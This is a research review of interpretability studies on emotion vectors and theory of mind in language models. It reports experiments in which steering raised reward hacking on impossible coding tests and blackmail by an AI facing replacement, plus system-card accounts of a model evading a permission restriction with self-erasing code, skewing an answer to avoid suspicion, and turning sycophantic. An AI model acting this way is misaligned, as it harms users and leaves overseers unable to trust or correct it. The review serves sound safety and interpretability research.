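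Much of the map therefore reflects which words occur in which stories. The exception is arousal, which correlated at only 0.18 in the embeddings, so the network's layers must produce most of the separation between intense and mild emotions. But Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it is a distinct second dimension only in the later layers and only with the full list of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

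The map is a useful sanity check on the vectors, but a model with an excellent map could still attribute the husband's anger to his wife.

### Whose emotion, and for how long?

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that should draw a reply with a different emotional tone, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They measured the vectors' scores at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The scores at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content much better (*r* = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (*r* = 0.59). The vectors thus track the emotion relevant to the next words, whoever it belongs to. This is usually the user's emotion during the user's turn and the Assistant's during its own.

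The vectors can also switch from one person's emotion to another's within a sentence. The researchers wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later statement mentions both emotions again. When the text returned to the calm friend, the score for calm rose in the later layers and the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. This is close to the test with the furious husband and the calm wife, but these texts name both emotions, so the model only has to connect each person with the right word. Inferring who is angry from a letter that doesn't say so would be harder.

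Sofroniew and colleagues separated the speakers in a conversation by having a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They computed vectors for each party's emotion during that party's own turns and during the other's turns, which gave four sets. The vectors for the speaker's emotion closely matched whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and the vectors for the silent party's emotion also matched each other. But the speaker's vectors were nearly orthogonal to the silent party's, so a high score on one gives almost no information about the score on the other.

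The model therefore keeps one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. Neither set is specific to the Assistant, since the same pattern appeared when generic names replaced "Human" and "Assistant". The vectors from the original stories resemble the current speaker's. The other party's vectors also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so they may not represent only what the other party feels. Still, a general concept of anger alone would not require two sets of vectors.

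A person's anger normally lasts while they talk about something else. To look for a lasting state of this kind, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a character has a stated emotion but may hide it, discuss a neutral topic, write a story or talk about other people. They trained one probe on all of these to pick the character's emotion from 15 options:

| What the character does | Probe accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
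|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Despite these high scores, the researchers rejected the probe after running it on ordinary documents, where its scores were very low and the highest-scoring passages had little recognizable emotional content. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The pattern in the table is also odd, since a probe for a character's emotion should not do worse when the character expresses it openly. The researchers did find a separate representation for situations in which a character conceals an emotion.

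### Recalling an emotion without storing it

A model may still represent how a character feels even if one linear probe fails to detect it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any lasting state is either encoded nonlinearly or implicit in what attention can retrieve.

For every token, an attention head computes a key, which determines what the token will match, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The current token *t* has a query *qₜ*. The head compares this with the key *kₛ* of each token *s* up to and including the current one, and adds up the values *uₛ*:

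*output = Σₛ aₜₛuₛ*, where *aₜₛ* is proportional to *exp(qₜ · kₛ)*

A good match between query and key gives a token a large weight, and the weights add up to one. The model keeps the keys and values for the whole text, so a head can retrieve information from hundreds of tokens back even if no token in between carries it.

In the letter, the words "sick of your excuses" could produce an anger signal that disappears while the customer gives the washing machine's serial number. At "I want", a query could match the keys at the earlier complaint and bring the anger back. A probe at the serial number would therefore find no anger, even though the model could still retrieve it when needed. A recurrent network has only its running state, so it could not recover a signal that had disappeared from that state. The 16 texts about two people fit this account, because each person's emotion reappeared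 when the text mentioned that person again.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that attention gathers emotional information. They gave ten open models short accounts of events, written by people who had reported their own emotions, and asked which emotion the writer felt. They then replaced the attention heads' output at the last token with the output from a different account. This could change the model's answer to the other account's emotion, but only in a band of middle layers. In the smallest Llama model, the band was layers 9 to 11 of 16, and layer 9 was also the first in which the last token attended to emotionally important words. The experiment shows that attention collects an emotion for an immediate answer, but not that it retrieves someone's mood several paragraphs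 later.

For predicting text, recalling a character's emotion when it is needed may work as well as storing it continuously. But with recall on demand, an emotion vector represents the emotion that matters at one point in the text, not the character's mood. If the model keeps track of a mood, it does so by using attention heads to search the stored text.

### Emotions or the concepts around them?

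According to appraisal theory, an established account in psychology, emotions arise from how people evaluate a situation, for example whether it is pleasant and who caused it. Guilt and sadness are both unpleasant, but people feel guilty about things they did themselves. If models represent emotions in a similar way, changing the evaluation should change the emotion.

Tak and colleagues experimented on the smallest Llama model, using people's written accounts of situations. The writers had also rated their situations on 23 dimensions, including pleasantness and whether someone else was responsible. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations, which gave a direction for each dimension. They removed the part each direction shared with the others, then added the remainder to the activations at layer 9. Increasing the sense that someone else was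 responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it produced more "guilt". Increasing pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride". The same changes had no effect in late layers and gave implausible results in early ones.

This is better evidence than the map, because the answers changed in the way that a theory of emotion predicts. But the model was choosing an emotion label rather than continuing someone's text. Tak and colleagues also analyzed only the accounts on which the model's answer agreed with the writer's own label. This is a reasonable way to study how the model gets answers right, but it excludes the errors, which are especially informative on Harding's standard. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model.

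Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, also question whether the middle layers encode emotion itself. They applied sparse autoencoders to three open models processing 9,870 texts, again labeled with emotions that the writers had reported themselves. For each emotion, they took the most active features and sorted them by their written descriptions. Features for syntax and formatting appeared first, then features for topics and events, and finally features for emotion. A "community gathering" feature, for instance, is often active for texts about joy, but it represents a kind of event, not the feeling. Shu and colleagues conclude that probes in middle layers, including those of Tak and colleagues, probably succeed by detecting concepts that correlate with emotion.

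However, this result depends on the labels. Language models helped write the descriptions of the features, and another language model sorted the topics into the three groups. Every prompt also ended by asking which emotion the text implied, so the late features might be active because the model is about to write an emotion word. They would then reflect the model's answer more than its understanding of the writer. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that later layers respond to meaning, and their results don't depend on such a question.

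The autoencoders also showed that models represent some emotions more distinctly than others. Shu and colleagues switched off features one at a time and measured the effect on each emotion's score. Anger, joy and fear each had many features of their own, but the features behind "disgust" were about general negative sentiment and emotional turmoil. The smallest model was correspondingly poor at recognizing disgust, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.28, compared with 0.79 for joy. Scaling a small set of features up or down raised the score for disgust to 0.68. The model therefore already had most of the information needed to recognize disgust, even though no single feature stood for it. A larger autoencoder might find one.

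### Other languages and smaller models

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether emotion directions carry over between languages and kinds of writing. They took directions from artificial sentences, each rewritten to express several emotions, and compared them with directions from eight collections of human writing, including Hindi short stories, Italian YouTube comments and old German plays. The average direction for each emotion was very similar in the artificial and human texts, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. But probes correctly identified the emotion of an individual text only 39% to 47% of the time, which is above chance but modest for what the paper calls a "universal emotional subspace". Averaging over many texts removes most of the variation that makes an individual writer's emotion hard to identify. The distances between emotions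 also varied between collections, especially in the OLMo models, where about half the layers of one version were badly distorted.

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports valence and arousal in the autoencoder features of two models, in both English and Chinese. The features were collected from single words associated with each of 26 emotions, such as "joyful" for joy. Hollowell found much of the map in word embeddings, so this result may describe the emotional vocabulary of the two languages more than any ability to recognize emotion in context.

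Small models organize emotions in similar ways. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used the same procedure to compute vectors for 21 emotions in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the six model families agreed closely on which emotions are similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. In those five families, the correlation between each base model and its post-trained version was at least 0.92. This fits the argument from prediction, because the similarities between emotions exist before post-training. The sixth family, represented by a very small Gemma model, had poorly organized emotion representations until post-training.

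For two of the models, Jeong also computed vectors from text that the models wrote themselves and varied eight technical choices, such as the layer and the position in the text. The correlation between the resulting maps fell to about 0.02 or 0.03. Two studies can therefore disagree about the same model because of their procedures alone, so replications like Hollowell's have good reason to copy the original method closely.

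### What else the vectors might detect

Researchers often check a vector by reading the passages where it scores highest. Hollowell ran the Gemma vectors on 47,274 documents and found that the top passages for most vectors fit the emotion. But most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. The scores peaked on words such as "didn't" and "couldn't", and a patent for a combustion engine was among the top results for both emotions.

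Hollowell then counted how often the highest-scoring token was structural, meaning a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". This was true of 51.5% of the emotion vectors and 66.0% of 200 random directions. Meaningful words therefore score highest more often for emotion vectors than by chance, and part of the problem comes from looking only at extreme scores. Still, the highest-scoring token for about half of the emotion vectors has no emotional meaning.

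Some of these peaks may not be errors. The most common structural peaks were on digits in the placeholders that replace people's names in a set of anonymized chats, as when a person identified by a placeholder "was overjoyed". If models summarize sentiment at names and punctuation, as Tigges and colleagues found, it would make sense for them to store a person's emotion at that person's name. Hollowell proposes removing the emotion directions only at structural tokens to see whether the model gets worse, but hasn't run the experiment.

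Sixteen of the fear vectors shared most of their top passages, and Hollowell says that on those passages they behave together like "a single racing-heart detector". A racing heart also accompanies excitement and exercise, so these vectors may track a surface correlate of fear rather than fear itself. The vectors don't simply detect emotion words, though. Across the top 20 documents for each vector, Hollowell found the emotion's own name in 148, but the score peaked on that name in only nine of those.

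Khan and colleagues examined whether the models use the emotion directions. In their two Qwen models, a probe given only a tweet's scores on the eight emotion vectors correctly classified the tweet as positive or negative 88.7% and 90.7% of the time. Accuracy was 53% to 54% with random directions, and 91.7% and 93.5% with the full activations. They then removed part of the emotion directions from the activations and had the models classify the tweets. As a control, they removed random directions, matching the size of the change. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the control in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

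Khan and colleagues conclude that these results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism". The space spanned by the emotion directions contains between 41% and 67% of the direction that separates positive from negative texts, compared with about 1% or less for the same number of random directions. Removing that space could therefore worsen the models' performance just because it removes the difference between positive and negative.

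A better test would measure whether the removal makes a model confuse anger with fear, which is also negative. Shu and colleagues came closer to this when they switched off certain late features and found that the score for one emotion changed while the others stayed much the same. But their models had to name an emotion, which people rarely do when they write an angry letter.

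## Do the emotion signals drive behavior, and is it emotion that drives it?

People rarely have to name an emotion. Their emotions matter mostly while they are doing something else, such as getting a refund or meeting a deadline. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore recorded what Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when they steered it with emotion vectors as it chose between activities, wrote code and managed a company's email.

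### Preferences

The researchers listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model which activity it would prefer in every pair, presenting each pair in both orders, and converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

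They then asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured the vectors' scores on the words describing it. The model tended to prefer activities that scored high on "blissful" (*r* = 0.71) and to avoid those that scored high on "hostile" (*r* = −0.74). To test whether the vectors contribute to these preferences, the researchers added a vector at the words describing only half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with a rival would win 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated more strongly with preference also shifted it more (*r* = 0.85).

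The model therefore uses something in these vectors when it chooses. It is less clear that it uses emotion, because a scale from good to bad would produce much the same pattern. The steering was also very strong, at half the average size of the residual stream, so the results may not reflect how the model normally chooses.

### Cheating and blackmail

The next experiments used a fifth to a tenth of that strength and were about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test without doing the task behind it. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. One task is to write a function that adds up 100,000 numbers within 0.0001 seconds. Python's own function takes about five times as long. But the numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so a formula gives the total immediately. The model can report that the time limit is unrealistic,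 or write a function that checks a few entries and applies the formula. That function will silently give wrong totals for other lists.

In one unsteered run, the "desperate" score rose as attempts failed and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. Steering showed that the signal can also affect whether the model reward hacks. Over the seven tasks, the rate of reward hacking was about 5% with "desperate" subtracted at strength 0.1 and about 70% with it added at the same strength. "Calm" had the opposite effect. The rate was about 65% when it was subtracted and 10% when it was added.

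For blackmail, the model played Alex, an AI that reads a company's email. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too readily to blackmail anyone. At strength 0.05, the results for Alex and for the list-summing task were:

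| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so these results, unlike the preferences, don't fit a scale from good to bad. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot reduced it, because Alex exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail and left Alex with few moral reservations. Rage similarly spoils people's plans, and nervousness holds people back. Vectors that only made the text nastier would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

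Subtracting a vector pushes the activations just as far whether or not the signal was there, so the 0% results don't show that the 22% of ordinary runs that ended in blackmail depended on desperation. Some correlational evidence that they did comes from six versions of the scenario with 50 runs each. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" scores before Alex had written anything, though the relationship was imperfect.

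Steering could also change the model's behavior without leaving any emotional trace in the text. With "desperate" added, the model cheated on the list task in the same even tone as an unsteered run. With "calm" subtracted, it cheated in the same way but used capital letters, interrupted itself and openly asked whether it was supposed to cheat. In the blackmail scenario, adding "desperate" at the same strength made Alex's reasoning frantic. Someone who reads only the text may therefore miss the signal in some settings.

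Adding the signal for a pleasant emotion ("happy", "loving" or "calm") made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, and subtracting it made the model harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model with "loving" added called this a profound gift.

### Smaller models

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, for example from aggressive to calm or from neutral to desperate. The emotion shifted in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases, as measured by a separate emotion classifier. In GPT-2, the smallest and oldest model, raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised that of joy from 0.001 to 0.527.

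These tests measured the tone of the text, so a vector that only encoded cheerful vocabulary would pass them. In one Llama model, stronger steering made the text incoherent and raised its perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is, from about 15 to 1,870. The results from the small models show that emotion vectors can control emotional expression in models of almost any size, but not that they affect decisions.

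### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) measured decisions in open models, with more controls. They used 200 sentences to build a direction for pain in each of 25 models. Half the sentences described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and the rest described related things such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. The direction separated the two halves in every model. Sentences about injuries that don't hurt scored well below sentences about pain, though somewhat above the other controls.

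The researchers then had Qwen 2.5 models choose between two buttons with stated effects. They first fine-tuned the models to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they compared the pain direction with fear, sadness and random directions of the same length. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the harmful button:

| Harmful button and its alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
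|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

Strong steering in any direction disturbs a model somewhat, so the comparison with random directions matters. In a further check with 100 random directions, no more than five matched the pain direction's effect on any one of these four choices. The steered model also answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the steering hadn't simply broken it.

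Yet the model didn't behave much like someone in pain. When told that one button would relieve its pain and the other would do nothing, it chose relief in 56% of trials, compared with 86% without steering. It deleted the photos more often when told it would get nothing in return (75%) than when told it would get relief (55%). Tagliabue and colleagues don't describe its choices as a preference for harm, because when they asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. They suggest that the state may resemble the passive despair of animals that can't escape pain. A less psychological explanation is also possible, in which steering draws the model toward whichever description involves a painful loss.

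The effects also depend on the strength of the steering. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button came first. Without steering, conversations in which users insulted or dismissed the model activated the direction, but the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials. So amplifying the direction can cause harmful choices, but there is no sign that the direction causes them without steering.

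Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, repeated the choice between the photos and the lamp. The same fine-tuned model deleted the photos in 83% of trials under pain and 16% under sadness. Without fine-tuning, the rates were 80% and 29%. But in a related task, where the button that deleted the photos promised relief and the other did nothing, button order had a large effect. The model without fine-tuning deleted the photos in 92% of trials when the relief button came first and 16% when it came second.

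Ferrara also asked steered models whether anything about their state had changed. The 32-billion-parameter model never named pain in 2,880 steered trials, even though a linear probe could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly. As with the composed reward hacking, a signal affected a model's behavior without appearing in what the model wrote about itself.

The two studies differ on whose pain the direction represents. Tagliabue and colleagues found that it responded to hostility toward the model but not to a user's suffering. Ferrara aimed the same 20 insults and threats at the model, the user and a coworker. In the late layers, they scored higher when aimed at the user or the coworker than at the model, and the reverse was true only in some early and middle layers. The direction therefore carries some information about who is being hurt, but it isn't clearly a signal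 of the model's own pain.

### Emotions or situations?

The pain direction came from sentences about pain but did not produce pain's most typical effect. A vector's name describes the texts it came from and may not describe what it does in the model. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises the same problem for the emotion vectors. The model may represent situations, including how many options an agent has left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People tend to use desperate language to describe an agent with no options left. A vector computed from stories about desperation would then overlap with the representation of having no options, and steering with it would work because of that overlap.

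Peiris bases the argument on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. According to Peiris, the card describes three kinds of misconduct, and emotion vectors play a different part in each.

In some tests, the model took destructive actions while working on a task. Vectors for positive emotions made these actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions such as paranoia and for personality traits such as perfectionism made them less common. Since perfectionism isn't an emotion, Peiris thinks the simplest explanation is that both paranoia and perfectionism make the model treat its situation as one that calls for care.

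In other episodes, the model kept failing at a task. The "desperate" score was high while the model was stuck and dropped when it found a way forward, even if that was a cheat. In one case, the model had to prove something that can't be proved. The score rose during its honest attempts, fell when it decided to set the free variables to zero, and rose briefly when it doubted that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores went up as it confidently presented the resulting proof, which was wrong. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong proof odd if the vectors represent emotions, but natural if they track the situation of having an answer to hand in.

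The last kind was concealment. In one episode, the model got around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself afterward. In another, it widened a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious. Anthropic examined these episodes with sparse autoencoder features and a tool that translates activations into words. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, but Peiris notes that the card doesn't report emotion scores.

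The confident wrong proof is weak evidence against emotion. People are often pleased with wrong answers, because their feelings depend on what they believe they achieved. The vectors also track the emotion relevant to the next words, and a model that confidently presents a wrong proof is still writing confident text.

Peiris also sees a conflict between the first two kinds of episode, because negative emotions prevent misconduct in one and precede it in the other. These episodes conflict only if all negative emotions should have the same effect, but anxiety can make an employee check everything twice, while desperation can lead to cutting corners. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same difference, since adding "desperate" and subtracting "nervous" both increased blackmail. Peiris objects that a theory is hard to falsify if it lets people explain each result with a different emotion. That is fair, but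 a theory that lets people explain each result with a different situation has the same problem.

Peiris's most interesting evidence is that the model's text stayed composed while it reward hacked. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, more of it should make the model visibly desperate. That doesn't follow, because desperation doesn't always show. An accountant who falsifies the books to save a failing company may be desperate and still keep the entries neat. The same vector did make Alex frantic, so whether the emotion shows seems to depend on the setting, and an assistant has probably learned to write about code in an even tone. The composed cheating does count against another explanation, in which steering makes the text sound desperate and the model then acts consistently with what it wrote. The text didn't sound desperate, so the vector must have influenced the choice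 of solution in some other way. But a representation of having no options left could do that as well as an emotion could.

Peiris also says that steering with desperation changed the model's tone but not its behavior, and concludes that making a model calmer might have only a superficial effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found the opposite on the list task, where cheating rose from 30% to 100% while the tone stayed the same.

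Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the concealment episodes to decide between the two readings. If the probe readings stay flat while the concealment features are active, the representations that matter lie outside the emotion vectors, and a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most dangerous behavior. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for reward hacking become active before "desperate" does, and comparing the directions of the concealment features with the emotion vectors. The card makes such a comparison for a feature representing unsafe code. The emotion vectors closest to that feature have a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. Peiris notes that Anthropic may already have the results of these tests.

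Emotion-vector scores during concealment would be very useful for deciding what to monitor, but less so for deciding what the vectors represent. Flat scores would show that concealment doesn't depend on these emotions, but desperation could still cause reward hacking. High scores wouldn't rule out Peiris's reading either, because situations and emotions usually go together. Flat scores are also hard to interpret because Sofroniew and colleagues found a separate representation for emotions that a character hides, so the standard vectors might miss an emotion when the model is hiding something.

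Anthropic reports in the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake. It also reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This fits the idea that models represent their situation in some detail, but a model could represent both a broken rule and an emotion about it.

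The two hypotheses may also be more similar than they seem. If appraisal theory is right, emotions come from evaluations of situations, and a person becomes desperate mostly because they have few options, little time and a lot at stake. The hypotheses would differ when two agents face the same situation but feel differently about it.

### Do the signals do what emotions do?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions have two main functions, interpreting situations and reorganizing how a person responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling for emotion, so a language model could in principle meet their standard.

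They find partial support for the first function, because the model evaluates what is emotionally important in a conversation. But they think the vectors are too consistent. Brain imaging studies haven't found a reliable signature for each emotion, and the pattern for fear varies between people and occasions. They conclude that a stable fear vector looks more like a learned concept of fear than an emotional process. This objection seems weak, because the consistency comes partly from the method. Each vector averages the activations from 1,200 stories, which would hide a lot of variation between cases of fear.

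The second function is where they see the larger gap. Every pass through the network performs the same fixed sequence of computations, and they argue that emotional representations merely influence the output, as any other part of the context does. They see no narrowing of attention, faster decisions or change in motivation. (They also attribute the 72% blackmail rate to adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, when "desperate" alone produced it, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

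A fixed sequence of computations doesn't rule out changes in attention, though. Steering adds *αv* to the activation from which later attention heads compute their queries. If *W* is the matrix that a head uses for this, then, ignoring normalization and changes to the keys, the match between the current token and an earlier token *s* changes from *qₜ · kₛ* to

*(qₜ + αWv) · kₛ*

An emotion vector can therefore shift attention toward some earlier words and away from others. Researchers could measure whether the "afraid" vector shifts attention toward words about threats.

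There is already some evidence that emotion vectors affect speed and motivation. A model that reasons in writing can vary how long it thinks before it acts. In the Mythos Preview experiments that Peiris describes, emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated, and negative emotions pushed it to stop and think. In the preference experiment, the vectors also changed what the model would choose to do, which is at least part of motivation.

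We still lack evidence that the emotion signals last the way human moods do. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, and an angry customer may be short with the next person who calls. Even if the model can recall a character's mood when it becomes relevant, most people's moods also affect how they act in unrelated situations. A good test would be to steer the model with "desperate" during one task, stop steering, and see whether it cuts corners on an unrelated task later in the same conversation.

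Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic claim less than Goldenberg and Gross ask for. They define functional emotions as patterns of behavior that are modeled on people under the influence of an emotion and that representations of emotion concepts help produce. They don't claim that the model feels anything or that these representations are the only cause of blackmail or cheating. They also acknowledge differences from human emotions, such as the lack of a body. But they reject the idea that the behavior is "just" role play and therefore unimportant. The Assistant is also a character that the model plays, so whatever shapes the character shapes what the system does to its users. The steering results support their position.

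*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a middle position, that models have a "limited but genuine" emotional organization but no emotional character. This fits the evidence on duration well, but it assumes that the vectors represent emotion concepts, which Peiris disputes.

### What is in the vector?

Steering with "desperate" adds everything that sets its stories apart, which may include deadlines, debts and threats as well as particular words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how well words alone identify the emotion, using the same kind of stories for 12 emotions. The study averaged each story's word vectors, which ignore context. These averages were enough to identify the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. The other words in a story therefore provide plenty of clues to the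 emotion even when its name is banned.

The Tylenol test showed that vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though it couldn't separate fear from danger. The steering results from Sonnet 4.5 are strong evidence that the model uses the emotion signals, because several vectors changed several kinds of behavior in different and mostly sensible ways. They are much weaker evidence that the signals track emotion itself, since a vector that mixes an emotion with its usual circumstances could have the same effects.

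It is also uncertain whose desperation mattered in the blackmail scenario. Without steering, the "desperate" score jumped when Alex read Kyle's plea to keep the affair secret, and the vector is not specific to the Assistant. The researchers steered throughout the evaluation, so they may also have made Kyle seem more desperate and therefore easier to blackmail. Steering only while Alex reads Kyle's emails in one test, and only while Alex writes in another, would separate the two effects.

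Researchers could separate emotion from situation in a similar way. They could compute one vector from stories in which calm characters run out of options, and another from stories in which desperate characters still have several good options. They could then remove what the two vectors share and steer with what remains of each. If the vector for having no options still increased reward hacking and the vector for desperation no longer did, Peiris would be right about reward hacking, regardless of what the emotion probes showed during concealment.

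## How do language models keep track of what a character believes?

Emotions are hard to separate from situations because desperate people are usually in desperate situations. Beliefs are easier to isolate because they can be false. When a character is wrong about the facts, a model that tracks only the facts will mispredict what the character does. Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children can track such beliefs. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) summarizes the best-known version, from a 1985 study by Baron-Cohen and colleagues. Sally puts a ball into a box and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the ball to a basket. Children are asked where Sally will look when she returns. The correct answer is the box, because Sally didn't see Anne move the ball.

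The Sally-Anne task is meant to measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict behavior. A language model's correct answer is weak evidence of this ability, because the model may have memorized the famous story. Even with a new story, a model can pass by always naming the object's first location. A fair test therefore also includes a true-belief version, in which Sally watches Anne move the ball, so the first location is the wrong answer. A model that gets both versions right must at least be sensitive to what Sally saw.

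### Early successes and failures

To rule out memorization, Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. Ullman (2023) showed that small changes to such tasks could make a model fail. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate inside. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. In many examples of this kind, GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed the altered one.

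In *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), Sclar and colleagues automated the search for such failures with a program that looks for stories that are difficult for models and writes questions about them. They attribute the failures partly to weakness in state tracking, which means keeping track of what has changed in the story. Training on the generated stories raised accuracy on established benchmarks by up to 29 percentage points. Sclar and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training data contains little text that requires theory of mind. If so, the argument from prediction is weaker for false beliefs than for emotions. Characters are usually right about ordinary facts, such as where they left the wine, so a model that predicts from the facts alone would seldom be wrong.

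In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) measured models' ability to track a character's beliefs at different points in training. In one of their stories, David leaves wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage then ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge". Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, learned to favor "garage", and only late in training. They did so only with the "thinks" ending, and tended to favor "fridge" with the other.

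The word "thinks" also made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to David when he had watched Marta move the wine. Writers often use "thinks" for someone who is mistaken, so the models had probably learned to treat the word as a cue for false belief. Post-training helped the 13-billion-parameter model with the ending without "thinks", but it didn't remove this bias.

The researchers also asked about Marta, who always knows where the wine is. After "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model favored the garage, and it did so more strongly when David falsely believed the wine was there than when he didn't. The model could report where the wine was at the beginning and end of the story and who had moved it, but not who had put it in the garage. It had some of the information needed to distinguish the two characters' beliefs, but didn't reliably connect that information to the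 right person.

### How newer models do

Short false-belief stories are no longer very difficult for language models. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models gave the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. GPT-5 put almost 100% on the container that matched the character's belief and nothing on the object's true location. The older GPT-4o was inconsistent, averaging 43% for the correct container in one condition and about 77% in others.

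Longer stories are harder. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, used three benchmarks about household activities, interactions between several people, and conversations in which people know different things. They also built a system in which the model translates each story into formal actions, such as "move" and "tell", and a program works out the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

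| | Household activities | Several people | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning in writing | 69.4 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the program | 90.9 | 88.6 | 79.3 |

Without the program, Claude correctly answered 93.3% of the household benchmark's questions about beliefs, but only 51.5% of those about goals. Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly expose errors in parsing stories and tracking events, not in reasoning about beliefs. This seems too strong, because their program also records what each character has seen and heard, which leaves a model little to work out when it answers a false-belief question. Yi and colleagues also inspected 40 errors that GPT-4o still made with the program's help, and in 27 of them the record was correct but the model reasoned from it incorrectly.

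In story-based tests, the model only reads about events and takes no part in them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) instead tests whether models can induce beliefs through planning and action. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 21 points below them.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play games that reward predicting an opponent. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game and did better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. But a model can earn a good payoff without predicting well. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's choice before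 making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

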